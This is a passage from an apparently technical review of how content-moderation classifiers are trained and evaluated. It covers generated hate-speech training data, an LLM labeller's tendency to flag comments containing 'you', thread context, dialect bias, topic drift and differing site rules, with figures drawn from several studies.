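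Toxic text generated by language models is even more repetitive. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had models rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones to train a system that turns toxic text into neutral text, which is a different task from moderation. The human-written toxic sentences contained 390 different insults, while the generated versions of the same material contained 293 to 367. The generated insults were also less evenly spread. One model, Qwen3-32B, used a single form of the f-word 15,413 times, while the most common insult in the human data occurred 6,080 times.

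Systems trained on these generated sentences scored 5% to 11% lower than one trained on the human sentences, on a combined measure of toxicity removal, preserved meaning and fluency. Vocabulary cannot fully explain the gap, since sets generated from film reviews contained up to 386 different insults but led to losses of 25% to 33%. Those losses arose largely because the resulting systems preserved less of the original meaning. Still, a moderation classifier trained on text like this would get thousands of examples of one insult and hardly any of many others.

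Generated text can also make the two sides of a conflict look more different than they are. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) compared 120 generated bullying conversations with ten "authentic" chats, in which teenagers role-played bullies, victims and supporters for research. The victim's supporters joked in 5.4% of their messages in the teenagers' chats but almost never in the generated ones. They apologised or spoke defensively in 25% of their messages in the teenagers' chats but in 99% in the conversations generated by Grok-2, where the bullies never did either. A classifier trained on Grok-2's conversations could learn to treat jokes as a sign of bullying and defensive replies as a sign of innocence.

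The models' bullies also differed in harshness. The teenagers playing bullies used 8.7 swear words per 100 words or word pieces. Llama's bullies used 8.9 and Grok's used 37.6, while GPT-4o's swore much less than the teenagers. Human judges found bullying in only two thirds of the excerpts from GPT-4o's conversations, although every prompt had asked for it. A developer who labelled text by what the prompt requested would have mislabelled many of these excerpts.

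A worse problem arises if the two classes come from different sources. A site that has few violations might generate some and use its own comments as the harmless examples. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, trained classifiers to tell real replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit from replies that nine open-weight models wrote in the same users' style. Accuracy was at least 85% at first, and still 70% to 80% after they tried several ways of making the generated replies more human. On the site's mixed training set, a classifier could reach a similar balanced accuracy by recognising machine-written text, without learning anything about the rule, and it would then flag hardly any of the abuse that people post.

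Generated and human text differ partly in vocabulary and grammar. According to the survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), generated text has a less varied vocabulary and more complex sentences. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that language models rarely swore in generated tweets, and that Llama wrote "ppl" and "omg" where people wrote "lol" and "u". Fine-tuning the models on real tweets raised swearing to about the human rate and reduced the differences in slang. If the same model generates both classes, the classifier can't use the source of the text to tell them apart, but its training data still doesn't show how people on the site write.

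### Training on PersonaHate

*PersonaHate* directly tests how well a classifier trained only on generated comments works on human-written ones. The researchers started with long posts from 4chan's politics board that Perspective had scored above 0.7 for attacks on identity. GPT-4o described the kind of person who would write each post. The researchers then removed near-duplicates, added 200,000 general character descriptions from another collection, and picked 2,285 characters that were as different from each other as possible.

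Eight language models then wrote a monologue of two or three sentences for each character about each of 34 identity groups, once with positive views and once with negative ones. That came to 155,380 prompts per model, or about 1.24 million in total. After the researchers filtered out refusals, 791,283 texts remained.

Four language models, OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard 3 labelled the texts. A text counted as hateful if at least four of these six systems labelled it hateful, which gave 109,788 hateful texts, or 13.9% of the total. For the training set, the researchers took up to 1,000 hateful texts about each group and the same number of harmless ones, for a total of 67,452 texts.

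The labels seem fairly good. They matched the majority of three human raters on 87% of a sample of 400 texts, and on 98% of the 281 texts where the raters were unanimous. However, four of the judges were language models that had also written some of the texts. The researchers counted texts with two or three votes as harmless, so the harmless class contains some borderline cases.

The mix of texts is still unlike that of any comment section. Every text is a short speech about an identity group, so the set has no everyday questions or swearing about unrelated subjects. Half of the prompts asked for positive views. If the models refused both kinds of prompt equally often and none of the positive texts counted as hateful, about 58% of the harmless texts would be positive. A classifier could then label many texts correctly by telling praise from contempt, but that is little help with harmless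 comments that are angry.

The researchers trained several small models on this data and tested them on one generated set, HateBenchSet, and three sets of human posts: HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab), Davidson (tweets) and Measuring Hate Speech, or MHS (comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit). BERT and DeBERTa-v3 are small language models that developers often train as classifiers, and Detoxify-BERT is a BERT model trained on real comments to detect toxicity. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

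| Model | Trained for this task on | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | PersonaHate | 86.9 | 64.5 | 74.3 | 67.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | PersonaHate | 88.9 | 71.3 | 78.8 | 70.9 |
| Detoxify-BERT | Real comments | 75.4 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Nothing, prompt only | 89.2 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Nothing, prompt only | 89.1 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 |

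BERT trained on PersonaHate beats Detoxify-BERT by 11.5 points on the generated text in HateBenchSet, but the two are about equal on human posts. Averaged over the three human sets, the PersonaHate model scores 68.9 and Detoxify-BERT 69.6. The PersonaHate model is 4.0 points behind on MHS and ahead by a point or less on the other two.

HateBenchSet may just be easier than MHS, so this doesn't yet prove that BERT learned misleading cues. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers did not train on PersonaHate, scores 19.1 points lower on MHS than on HateBenchSet, the same drop as BERT's. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested eight older detectors on MHS and on text from each of six language models. Macro-F1 was higher on the generated text in 46 of the 48 comparisons.

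Generated text is not always easy to classify, though. In the same tests, 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly passed 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46% of GPT-4's. Profanity was a poor cue for hate in GPT-4's output because it also appeared in harmless text, such as praise.

MHS also seems to suit Detoxify-BERT unusually well. On this set, Detoxify-BERT beats BERT, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 (65.8), although the last two are far stronger on the other three sets. The 4-point loss on MHS may therefore be due as much to what Detoxify-BERT learned to label as toxic as to any weakness of generated text.

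HateXplain allows a fairer comparison because F1 depends on the share of hateful posts, which is similar in HateXplain and HateBenchSet. The precision, recall and accuracy that *PersonaHate* reports for its judges imply that about 43% of the HateXplain posts were hateful, compared with 46% in HateBenchSet. BERT's F1 is 22.4 points lower on HateXplain than on HateBenchSet. The four small models trained only on PersonaHate drop by 17.6 to 29.5 points, while none of the 15 other models drops by more than 14.4. Detoxify-BERT, which has the same architecture as BERT, drops by 11.9. Roughly half of BERT's drop therefore remains after allowing for the easier test set, and misleading cues are a plausible explanation for that half.

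The drop from HateBenchSet to MHS is harder to interpret because a difference in prevalence could cause part of it. Even with unchanged error rates, a fall in the share of hateful items from 46% to 25% could lower an F1 of 0.87 to about 0.79. The comparison between BERT and Detoxify-BERT avoids this problem because both were tested on the same set, though a badly placed threshold could still explain some of the difference between them.

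The researchers also removed posts that the original annotators had labelled offensive but not hateful, which made up 29% of HateXplain and 77% of Davidson. A classifier that has mainly learned to recognise contempt would probably wrongly flag many of these posts. On a site that allows rudeness but bans hate, all the classifiers would probably do worse than they do in the table.

### More varied generated data

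*PersonaHate* reports that more varied training data helps, based on tests with DeBERTa-v3. The HateBenchSet figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported averages.

| Training data | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 texts, 1 group, 1 generator | about 84 | 63.7 | 48.5 | 62.2 |
| 2,000 texts, 34 groups, 8 generators | about 87 | 67.8 | 66.9 | 68.4 |
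| 10,000 texts, 5 groups, 1 generator | about 88 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 64.5 |
| 67,000 texts, 34 groups, 8 generators | 89.8 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 71.0 |

With 2,000 texts in both cases, moving from one group and one generator to the full range added 18 points on Davidson and 6 on MHS. With 10,000 texts about five groups, using eight generators instead of one raised average F1 by 3.9 points (p = 0.004). This is consistent with the idea that generators overuse different phrases. A phrase that only one generator overuses becomes a weaker cue for the classifier when seven others also produce texts about the same groups.

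The paper also reports a gain of 10.2 points from covering more groups, but its tables suggest that this compares 2,000 texts with 10,000, so part of the gain may come from the extra data. At 10,000 texts and one generator, going from five groups to 34 added 2.3 points. (The averages in the paper's text differ from those in its tables by up to about three points. The figures here are from the tables.)

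Between the last two rows of the table, the score rises by about 2 points on HateBenchSet, a generated test set, but by 11.0 on Davidson and 6.5 on MHS. A developer who tested only on HateBenchSet would have missed much of the benefit and might reasonably have decided that 10,000 texts from one generator were enough.

### Adding generated data to an existing classifier

Most sites would add generated text to a classifier that already works rather than train on generated text alone. For this use, *PersonaHate* reports significant gains in average F1 for every model tested. But that average includes the generated test set, HateBenchSet, and the result changes considerably when it is separated from the three human-written test sets.

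| Classifier before the extra training | Change on HateBenchSet | Average change on the three human sets |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa, trained on DynaHate | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on 13 hate-speech datasets | +4.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not trained for this task | +7.5 | +7.7 |

The four classifiers that had already trained on hate speech or toxicity improved mostly on generated text. Cardiff-RoBERTa, the strongest of them, lost 6.2 points on Davidson. Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, gained about as much on human posts as on generated ones. Part of that gain may come from learning where to draw the line between hateful and harmless posts. A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, rose from an average F1 of 9.1 to 67.4, probably because it had hardly ever answered "yes" before.

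Generated data looks more useful when a site must moderate comments on a new subject. *PersonaHate* generated 540 labelled texts on six recent topics, including masks, vaccines and the Capitol riot, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them. The model's F1 on a separate benchmark of hate about these topics rose from 61.0 to 76.7. Some much larger models missed nearly all the hate in certain categories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 3% of the hate about masks. A site that could quickly label 540 real comments on a new topic might do just as well, but it may not have them in the first days of a news event.

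Other experiments that trained on generated text and tested on human text differ in how well the generated text replaced real data. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), a BERT classifier trained on generated social media comments recognised emotions in real comments about as well as one trained on real comments, and was often better on the rarer emotions. In *Synthetic vs. Gold* (2025), Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues replaced some or all of the authentic training data for cyberbullying detection with generated data. Generated data alone did almost as well as authentic data, and the paper reports that combining the two did better than authentic data alone.

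In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), classifiers had to find which aspects of a course a student review mentioned. Training on generated reviews gave an F1 of 0.448, against 0.751 for real ones. Training on generated reviews first and real ones afterwards gave 0.753, so the generated reviews added almost nothing to what the classifiers learned from real ones. In *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification* (2025), adding generated articles to the training data reduced F1 on real news by an average of 7.1% for standard machine-learning methods.

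These are different tasks, and none of the studies explains why generated text transfers well in one and badly in another. Perhaps people and models often express emotions in the same common words, while fake news and implicit abuse depend more on what the writer is responding to. The amount of real data also matters. Early work such as *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) improved hate-speech detectors with as few as 10,000 generated examples, and usually got the best results with 240,000. It tested the detectors on datasets they had not trained on. *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets* (Kruschwitz and Schmidhuber, 2024) had mixed results with toxic language. Its generated data improved detection of patronising and condescending text, but it concluded that such data needed better quality and filtering.

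OpenAI's experiments suggest that generated examples lose value as real ones accumulate. Its classifier started from about 90,000 public examples, and adding 69,000 generated ones brought average precision for hateful content to 0.551. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's own traffic raised it to 0.843. These real examples had an advantage because the test data came from the same traffic. For graphic violence, the generated examples lowered average precision from 0.165 to 0.093, and the real ones then raised it to 0.443.

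Markov and colleagues also tried adding two generated examples for every labelled one. Instead of checking each generated text by hand, they labelled it according to what the prompt had asked for or the examples in the prompt. Adding these texts made the classifier worse. They suspect that wrong labels were the cause, and that earlier studies found a benefit because they started with very little real data.

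Language models can also be used only to label text that people wrote. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a project in which three language models voted on whether text showed media bias, producing 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on these labels matched ones trained on human labels. A site with plenty of unlabelled comments could use this approach to train a classifier on what its users wrote instead of on generated text. The classifier would still learn any errors that the labelling models share, so people would need to check a sample of the labels.

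## Features of real comments that written items leave out

Language models tend to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity, and a site that lets them label its comments would pass on this error. People write "you" because they are answering someone, but most written test items are not replies. Real comments differ from written items in several other ways, each of which tends to lower either TNR, because the classifier flags harmless comments, or TPR, because it misses violations. The table gives an invented example of each, again for the rule against attacking left-handed people. The parent comment is the one that a reply answers.

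| Feature | Example | Rate that mainly falls |
|---|---|---|
| Address to another user | "have you tried turning your scissors over" | TNR |
| Dependence on the parent comment | "yeah, every single one of them", in reply to an insult | Either |
| Abuse without offensive words | "three thousand years and they still can't work scissors" | TPR |
| Harmless use of offensive words | "cut my damn thumb on these stupid scissors" | TNR |
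| Quotation of abuse | "he called me a clumsy lefty idiot and nobody stepped in" | TNR |
| Dialect and misspelling | "im lefthanded to lol" | Mostly TNR |
| New topics | A joke about left-handers that refers to last night's match | TPR |

### Comments that address someone

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, label 1.25 million comments from news sites. Crowd raters had already labelled the same comments without seeing the parent comments. Each comment usually had four raters and counted as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic or very toxic. By this measure, 7.6% of the comments were toxic. Haiku, given the same question and definitions, flagged 22.3%.

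Haiku wrongly flagged non-toxic comments more often as they used more words like "you" and "your". Its false-positive rate was 12% for comments with no such words and 51% for those with four or more. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate, measured on a 5% sample, rose from 16.5% to 51.5%. The rate for a single rater, judged against the majority of the other raters, rose only from 6% to 10%. Comments with many such words also tend to be longer, but the rise appeared within each of five length bands.

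Even on the 73% of non-toxic comments where no rater had voted for toxicity, insult or any similar category, Haiku's false-positive rate rose from 8% for comments without a "you" to 43% for those with four or more. Some of Haiku's false positives may be rude comments that the raters missed. None of them called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, though many readers would agree with Haiku that it is. But Haiku also flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article".

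To test whether the word itself was responsible, Yue and Vance replaced second-person words with third-person ones, or the reverse, and had the models label both versions.

| Change | Comments | Flagged by Haiku | Flagged by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you" to "they" | Non-toxic replies at least two levels down a thread | 28.4% → 19.5% | 33.6% → 21.9% |
| "you" to "they" | Non-toxic comments that start a thread | 22.7% → 19.9% | 21.9% → 18.1% |
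| "you" to "they" | Toxic comments | 74.0% → 65.1% | 78.8% → 70.2% |
| "they" to "you" | Non-toxic replies at least two levels down | 9.8% → 14.6% | 13.8% → 20.1% |

The replacement rule is crude and produces phrases like "I bet them're wrong", so Sonnet also paraphrased each comment twice, once keeping "you" and once in the third person. Among the deeper non-toxic replies, Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person, so awkward grammar doesn't explain the result.

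Haiku flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words 39 points more often than those with none. Replacing the second-person words lowered the flag rate by 12 points, less than a third of that gap. The rest presumably comes from other features of comments that address someone, such as a question or a disagreement.

The error also distorts comparisons within a site. Second-person words appear in 23% of non-toxic top-level comments and 61% of non-toxic comments six or more replies down. The share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points with each reply level according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Replacing every "you" in the 5% sample removed two thirds of this false rise.

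Balanced accuracy hardly registers any of this. On the same sample, the replacement cut Haiku's flags on non-toxic comments from 18.8% to 15.8%, but it also cut flags on toxic ones from 65.0% to 60.7%. Balanced accuracy was 0.73 before and 0.72 after. Sonnet's was 0.76 both times. In effect, "you" raises the scores of toxic and non-toxic comments alike, so TNR falls while TPR rises. (Nobody relabelled the rewritten comments, so these figures assume that the change of pronoun left every correct label as it was.)

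The following balanced accuracies are calculated from the error rates that Yue and Vance report. At a model's own threshold, a comment counts as flagged if the model calls it toxic or, for a small classifier, if the comment's score reaches the usual threshold. At the crowd's flag rate, the threshold is set so that the model flags about as many comments as the crowd did.

| Labeller | TPR and TNR, own threshold | Balanced accuracy | TPR and TNR, crowd's flag rate | Balanced accuracy |
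|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.65, 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.37, 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.38, 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92, 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.28, 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Detoxify | 0.35, 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.54, 0.96 | 0.75 |
| CardiffNLP offensive | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.56, 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Dynabench hate | 0.16, 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.18, 0.93 | 0.56 |
| One crowd rater | 0.60, 0.94 | 0.77 | | |

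At its own threshold, Sonnet comes close to a single rater in balanced accuracy, but it makes different errors. It wrongly flags 23% of non-toxic comments, against 6.5% for the rater. At this prevalence, only about one in five of Sonnet's flags is right. Reducing the number of flags to the crowd's level costs the language models more in TPR than it gains them in TNR. It doesn't remove the bias either: all seven language models tested still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. (For the two Claude models, the lower flag rate also came with a different prompt, a rating from 0 to 100.)

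Of the two small classifiers at the bottom of the table, CardiffNLP's was trained on offensive tweets and does better on news comments than any of the language models. The Dynabench model was trained on hate speech that annotators wrote to fool a classifier, and its score of 0.55 is barely better than chance. That score is weak evidence against training on text written for the purpose, because the model detects hate speech and most toxic news comments are probably ordinary insults. On posts from the platform Gab that human annotators had labelled for hate speech, it matched the labels better than any other model tested.

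A test set of isolated sentences would be unlikely to reveal the "you" error. Its harmless items, such as "I can't stand left-handed scissors", usually serve as contrasts to hateful sentences about a group, and they address nobody. Haiku's TNR is 0.81 on all the non-toxic news comments, 0.88 on those without a "you", and 0.49 on those with four or more. An isolated sentence also has no position in a thread, and the effect of "you" depends on position. Removing "you" reduced Haiku's flags three times as much on deeper replies as on comments that started a thread, although both contained about two such words on average.

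A tester who suspects the problem can confirm it with a written pair like the two versions of the article recommendation. But how much it affects a given site depends on how often and in what way users address one another, which a tester can learn only from the site's own comments. When Haiku was asked the same question as each dataset's human labellers, it flagged harmless comments containing "you" more often than other harmless comments, by 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages and by 16.9 points on the news sites. In conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless turns address the other party, a "you" made no difference when Haiku judged toxicity, so a developer who tested only on chatbot data would have missed the problem.

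### The comment being answered

A classifier that sees a reply without the comment it answers can flag harmless replies and miss abusive ones. "Yeah, every single one of them" is harmless after a question about which buses run on Sundays and abusive after an insult to left-handers. Showing the parent comment to a language model seems the obvious remedy, and it should also make clear that "you" means just the person being answered.

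Showing Haiku the parent comment made its results worse. It flagged 30.9% of replies instead of 22.4%, and the false rise in toxicity grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per reply level. Its TPR on replies was 0.72 and its TNR was 0.73. Where the reply or its parent contained "you", replacing the word in both now removed only a quarter of the false rise. Haiku apparently reacts to more than the pronoun when the text includes both sides of an argument.

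Human ratings changed in the opposite direction. When another research team asked new raters to label 9,903 of the replies with the parent comment in view, the new raters called only 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. Haiku, shown the same parents, flagged 30.4%. Even if it caught every reply that the new raters called toxic, it also flagged about 30% of the replies they called non-toxic, so its TNR by their labels was at most about 0.70.

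The parent comment can also make a violation harder to detect. Without the parent, Haiku flagged 68% of toxic replies to toxic comments and 65% of toxic replies to civil ones. With the parent, it flagged 69% and 73%. Qwen, a smaller open-weight model, flagged 17% and 27% with the parent shown. These models seem to rate a toxic reply as milder when the parent is also toxic.

Changing the instructions did not help either. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone as "you" is not by itself toxic, it flagged slightly fewer comments overall (20.4% instead of 22.2%), but the false rise with depth grew. Adding eight labelled examples also increased it, and letting the model reason at length before answering increased it most.

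In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested how context changes the labels people give to machine-generated statements. They took 2,520 statements about eight identity groups and had GPT-4o write two conversations around each, one harmful and one benign. After they discarded the poor ones, 4,302 versions with context remained. When context changed a label, it was mostly from harmless to toxic for statements about Muslims, women or Black people, and mostly from toxic to harmless for the other five groups.

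Existing moderation tools were right on 63.6% of all the posts on average, and on 59.6% of those with context. About 40% of the posts were toxic with or without context, so a tool that never flagged anything would have been right about 60% of the time. The generated conversations show that the same sentence can need different verdicts depending on context, which a test item without a parent comment can't capture. They don't show how often context matters on a real site.

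### Offensive words and abuse

Abuse without offensive words mainly lowers TPR, and offensive words without abuse mainly lower TNR. How common each is in a dataset depends heavily on how researchers collected the posts. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, checked three datasets of social-media posts against lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the balanced accuracy of a rule that flags any post containing a listed word, excluding posts that annotators called offensive but not abusive.

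| Dataset | How researchers found the posts | Abusive posts with no listed word | Harmless posts with a listed word | Balanced accuracy of the word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | Searches for phrases such as "you are" and "gun control" | 74% | 6% | 0.60 |
| Founta | A random draw, enriched with slurs, swearing and negative posts | 46% | 8% | 0.73 |
| Davidson | A search for slurs, plus other posts by the users it found | 2% | 96% | 0.51 |

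The same word list catches 98% of the abuse in one dataset and 26% in another. A search for slurs also returns many harmless posts that contain them. The lists surely have gaps, so some of the abuse counted here as free of offensive words may contain unlisted ones.

Yin and Zubiaga then trained BERT on each of the three datasets. All three versions tended to pass abusive posts that contained no listed word. They also flagged harmless posts that did contain one, though this effect was weaker. The version trained on the Davidson data flagged such harmless posts much less often, presumably because nearly all of its harmless training examples contained a listed word, so the presence of one did little to distinguish them from abusive posts. A classifier for a site where users swear at one another in a friendly way therefore needs many such comments among its harmless training examples.

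Commercial services make both mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* tested five of them in 2024. The table gives TPR and then TNR on three datasets of human-written text: longer news comments with explicit abuse (Civil Comments), short posts with explicit abuse (HateXplain), and posts with implied stereotypes (SBIC).

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.80, 0.56 | 0.75, 0.87 |
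| Google Natural Language | 0.98, 0.42 | 0.96, 0.23 | 0.78, 0.50 |
| Microsoft Azure | 0.72, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.39 | 0.58, 0.68 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.74, 0.83 | 0.91, 0.59 | 0.47, 0.91 |
| Perspective | 0.79, 0.97 | 0.79, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.78 |

Perspective's balanced accuracy is 0.88 on Civil Comments, 0.69 on HateXplain and 0.62 on SBIC. The two lower scores have largely different causes. Every service has its lowest true negative rate on HateXplain, where it wrongly flags the largest share of non-hateful comments, and its lowest true positive rate on SBIC, where it misses the largest share of hateful ones. The results on Civil Comments are probably too high, because the audit kept only comments on which all annotators agreed. Some of the differences between datasets may also be due to their different definitions of hate.

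Some of the abuse was missed because the threshold was too high. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly implicit hate that a language model generated, Perspective caught only 25% of the hateful texts but wrongly flagged just 1.2% of the others. Its AUC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts with a moderate increase in false flags. On SBIC, its AUC was 0.74, so lowering the threshold would help less. Google's service flagged too many of the ToxiGen texts. It flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

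The audit also found that the services wrongly flag reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate and often repeat its words). Written test sets can cover both, as HateCheck does. In a real thread, though, the repeated words may come from the parent comment, and a classifier that receives only the reply cannot identify who wrote them first.

### Dialect and spelling

If a classifier associates a dialect with abuse, it flags more harmless comments in that dialect, which lowers its true negative rate (TNR). In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran an older public classifier, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in African-American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African-American English tweets and 0.15 for the Standard American English tweets. The classifier also flagged more of the African-American English tweets at every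 threshold between the lowest and the highest.

The median score in the first group was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produces most of the gap. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, and the dialect labels were another model's predictions. If one group contained more insults, part of the gap would reflect the insults rather than the dialect. Pairs such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying" would make a better test, because only the dialect differs.

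According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a 2019 study found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. Another study found that a widely used scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. In the 2019 study, the human labels in the training data were part of the cause. If the raters of a test set also mark harmless dialect as toxic, the classifier's mistake will count as a correct answer.

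Misspellings can make a classifier miss an insult, because the altered word may not match anything it learned, or flag a harmless comment, because a typo may resemble something it learned to flag. HateCheck includes altered spelling only in its hateful cases, so it can show whether a classifier misses misspelled hate but not whether it wrongly flags misspelled harmless comments. Casual spelling also affects measurement. The program Yue and Vance used to count second-person words does not recognise "u" or "y'all", so some of the comments they counted as having no "you" do address someone.

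### New topics

A classifier trained before a news event tends to miss abuse that depends on the names and jokes the event introduces. *Publish or Hold?* (Ranasinghe, Plum and colleagues, 2023), an older study, examined this problem in a decade of comments on Luxembourg's largest news site. The labels are moderators' decisions to publish a comment or archive it. The researchers trained several language models of the time on comments from 2011 to 2021 and tested them on comments from 2022. The best model caught 20% of the archived comments and passed 98% of the published ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.59.

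When two of the models were trained on one year at a time, those trained on years before 2015 mostly did very poorly on the 2022 comments. Those trained on the most recent years did better than the same models trained on the whole period. F1 for published comments hardly changed with the training year, but F1 for archived comments did, so the loss was mainly in the true positive rate (TPR). Comments from 2014 contained no arguments about Covid, which began in 2020, when the site received almost twice as many comments as usual.

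New topics may not fully explain the loss. Moderators archived 12% of comments in 2012, 29% in 2021 and 24% in the test year. A model trained on a year with few archived comments learns to give lower scores, so a lower threshold might have recovered part of the loss. The moderators may also have become stricter, in which case the older models had learned a more lenient standard. F1 alone can't separate these causes, but AUC would at least have shown how much of the loss came from the threshold.

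Either way, a fixed set of written items would not have revealed the decline, because an unchanged classifier gets the same score on HateCheck today as it did in 2020, even if the site's users now argue about different topics.

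## Differences between the benchmark's labels and a site's rules

If the Luxembourg moderators became stricter over the years, a comment that they would have published in 2012 could count as a violation in 2022, even though its text is the same. This is concept shift, a change in which comments count as violations. It happens when the rules differ or when different people apply them. In symbols, the same comment x has a different chance of being labelled a violation on the site than in the test set:

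P_site(y | x) ≠ P_test(y | x)

Concept shift can lower balanced accuracy even for a classifier that does its original job perfectly. Suppose a newspaper that bans all insults starts using a classifier that flags every attack on left-handed people and nothing else. Of 10,000 comments, 20 attack left-handers and 80 insult somebody for another reason. The classifier catches only the 20, so its TPR is 0.20, its TNR is 1 and its balanced accuracy is 0.60. On a test set written for the narrower rule, it would score 1. The 80 missed insults are a real problem for the newspaper, but more training on attacks against left-handers would not solve it.

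### How a comment gets its label

Whoever writes a test item chooses its label before writing the text. A sentence written to be hateful about left-handers is labeled hateful, and checkers then mainly confirm that it came out as intended. They also tend to discard doubtful items, as HateCheck did.

*HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ties its items to a real policy, the 41 guidelines on hate speech that Facebook had in November 2022. Annotators searched existing datasets for examples of each guideline, and about two thirds of the 7,704 items came from DynaHate. For some guidelines, they found almost no examples. They found only three for Facebook's ban on offering products or services that aim to change people's sexual orientation, for instance. The annotators wrote more examples or had GPT-3 generate them. A classifier trained on the older datasets would have had little chance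 to learn the ban on those offers.

Between one and seven further annotators checked each hateful item, and a single objection was enough to remove it. A site's moderators, however, have to decide on every borderline comment, often without knowing what the writer meant. About 3.6% of the items labelled harmless turned out to be hateful and were also removed.

### The same text under different rules

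Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, labelled the same 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, for a news livestream, an esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum. An ordinary insult breaks the rules for shopping reviews, but the other three sites allow it. The language models they tested often failed to change their verdicts to fit the rules in their prompts, especially when those rules permitted something that models usually treat as harmful. Three language models produced most of the reference labels, and human experts decided only the cases where all three disagreed. Some of the labels may therefore contain the same bias against permitting such content.

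How much a rule's wording matters depends on the category. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge 392 chatbot conversations under six definitions of each category. Depending on which two definitions were compared, the verdicts differed on 21% to 59% of the conversations for non-violent crime, but on at most 2% for hate speech. However, the conversations came from a benchmark with no hate-speech category, so most of them were probably not borderline cases of hate speech.

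People who judge the same comments can differ just as much. *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, 2021) covers 7,141 comments that moderators of the German newspaper Rheinische Post had blocked and 77,859 that they had published. Five paid online workers who had passed a screening test then judged each comment using the newspaper's own categories, which include advertising and complaints about moderation.

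The moderators had blocked only 1,516 of the 4,516 comments that a majority of the workers rejected. Scored as a classifier against the moderators' decisions, the workers' majority view would have a TPR of 0.21, a TNR of 0.96 and a balanced accuracy of 0.59. A classifier with that score would look barely useful, but this score comes from the majority view of five screened readers. One possible reason for the disagreement is that moderators often know which accounts to watch, while the workers saw only the comment.

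The best classifier trained and tested on the workers' majority labels had an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.791 for the best one trained and tested on the moderators' labels. All the comments came from the same newspaper, so the gap largely reflects how predictable the labels are. Assenmacher and colleagues warn that the gap doesn't show that the moderators are worse judges.

Based on the published counts, ranking the comments by how many of the five workers rejected them gives an AUC of about 0.70 against the moderators' decisions. A classifier trained on past decisions did better, which suggests that a classifier can learn some of a site's habits from the site's own data even if outsiders can't guess them.

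A classifier can sometimes rank comments about equally well for two different labels. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a commercial model of the same kind as Jev. The model's AUC was 0.79 on 142,658 news comments labelled for toxicity and 0.81 on 7,599 comments labelled for hate speech. The similar results are plausible because most hateful comments are also toxic.

To find comments that raters disagreed on, Yadav asked the model six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, and measured how undecided the answers were. This method had an AUC of 0.75 on the toxicity data but 0.52, close to chance, on the hate-speech data. A site that switched from a toxicity rule to a hate rule could therefore lose its way of choosing comments for human review, even if the model's ranking of comments remained useful.

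### What wrong labels do to the scores

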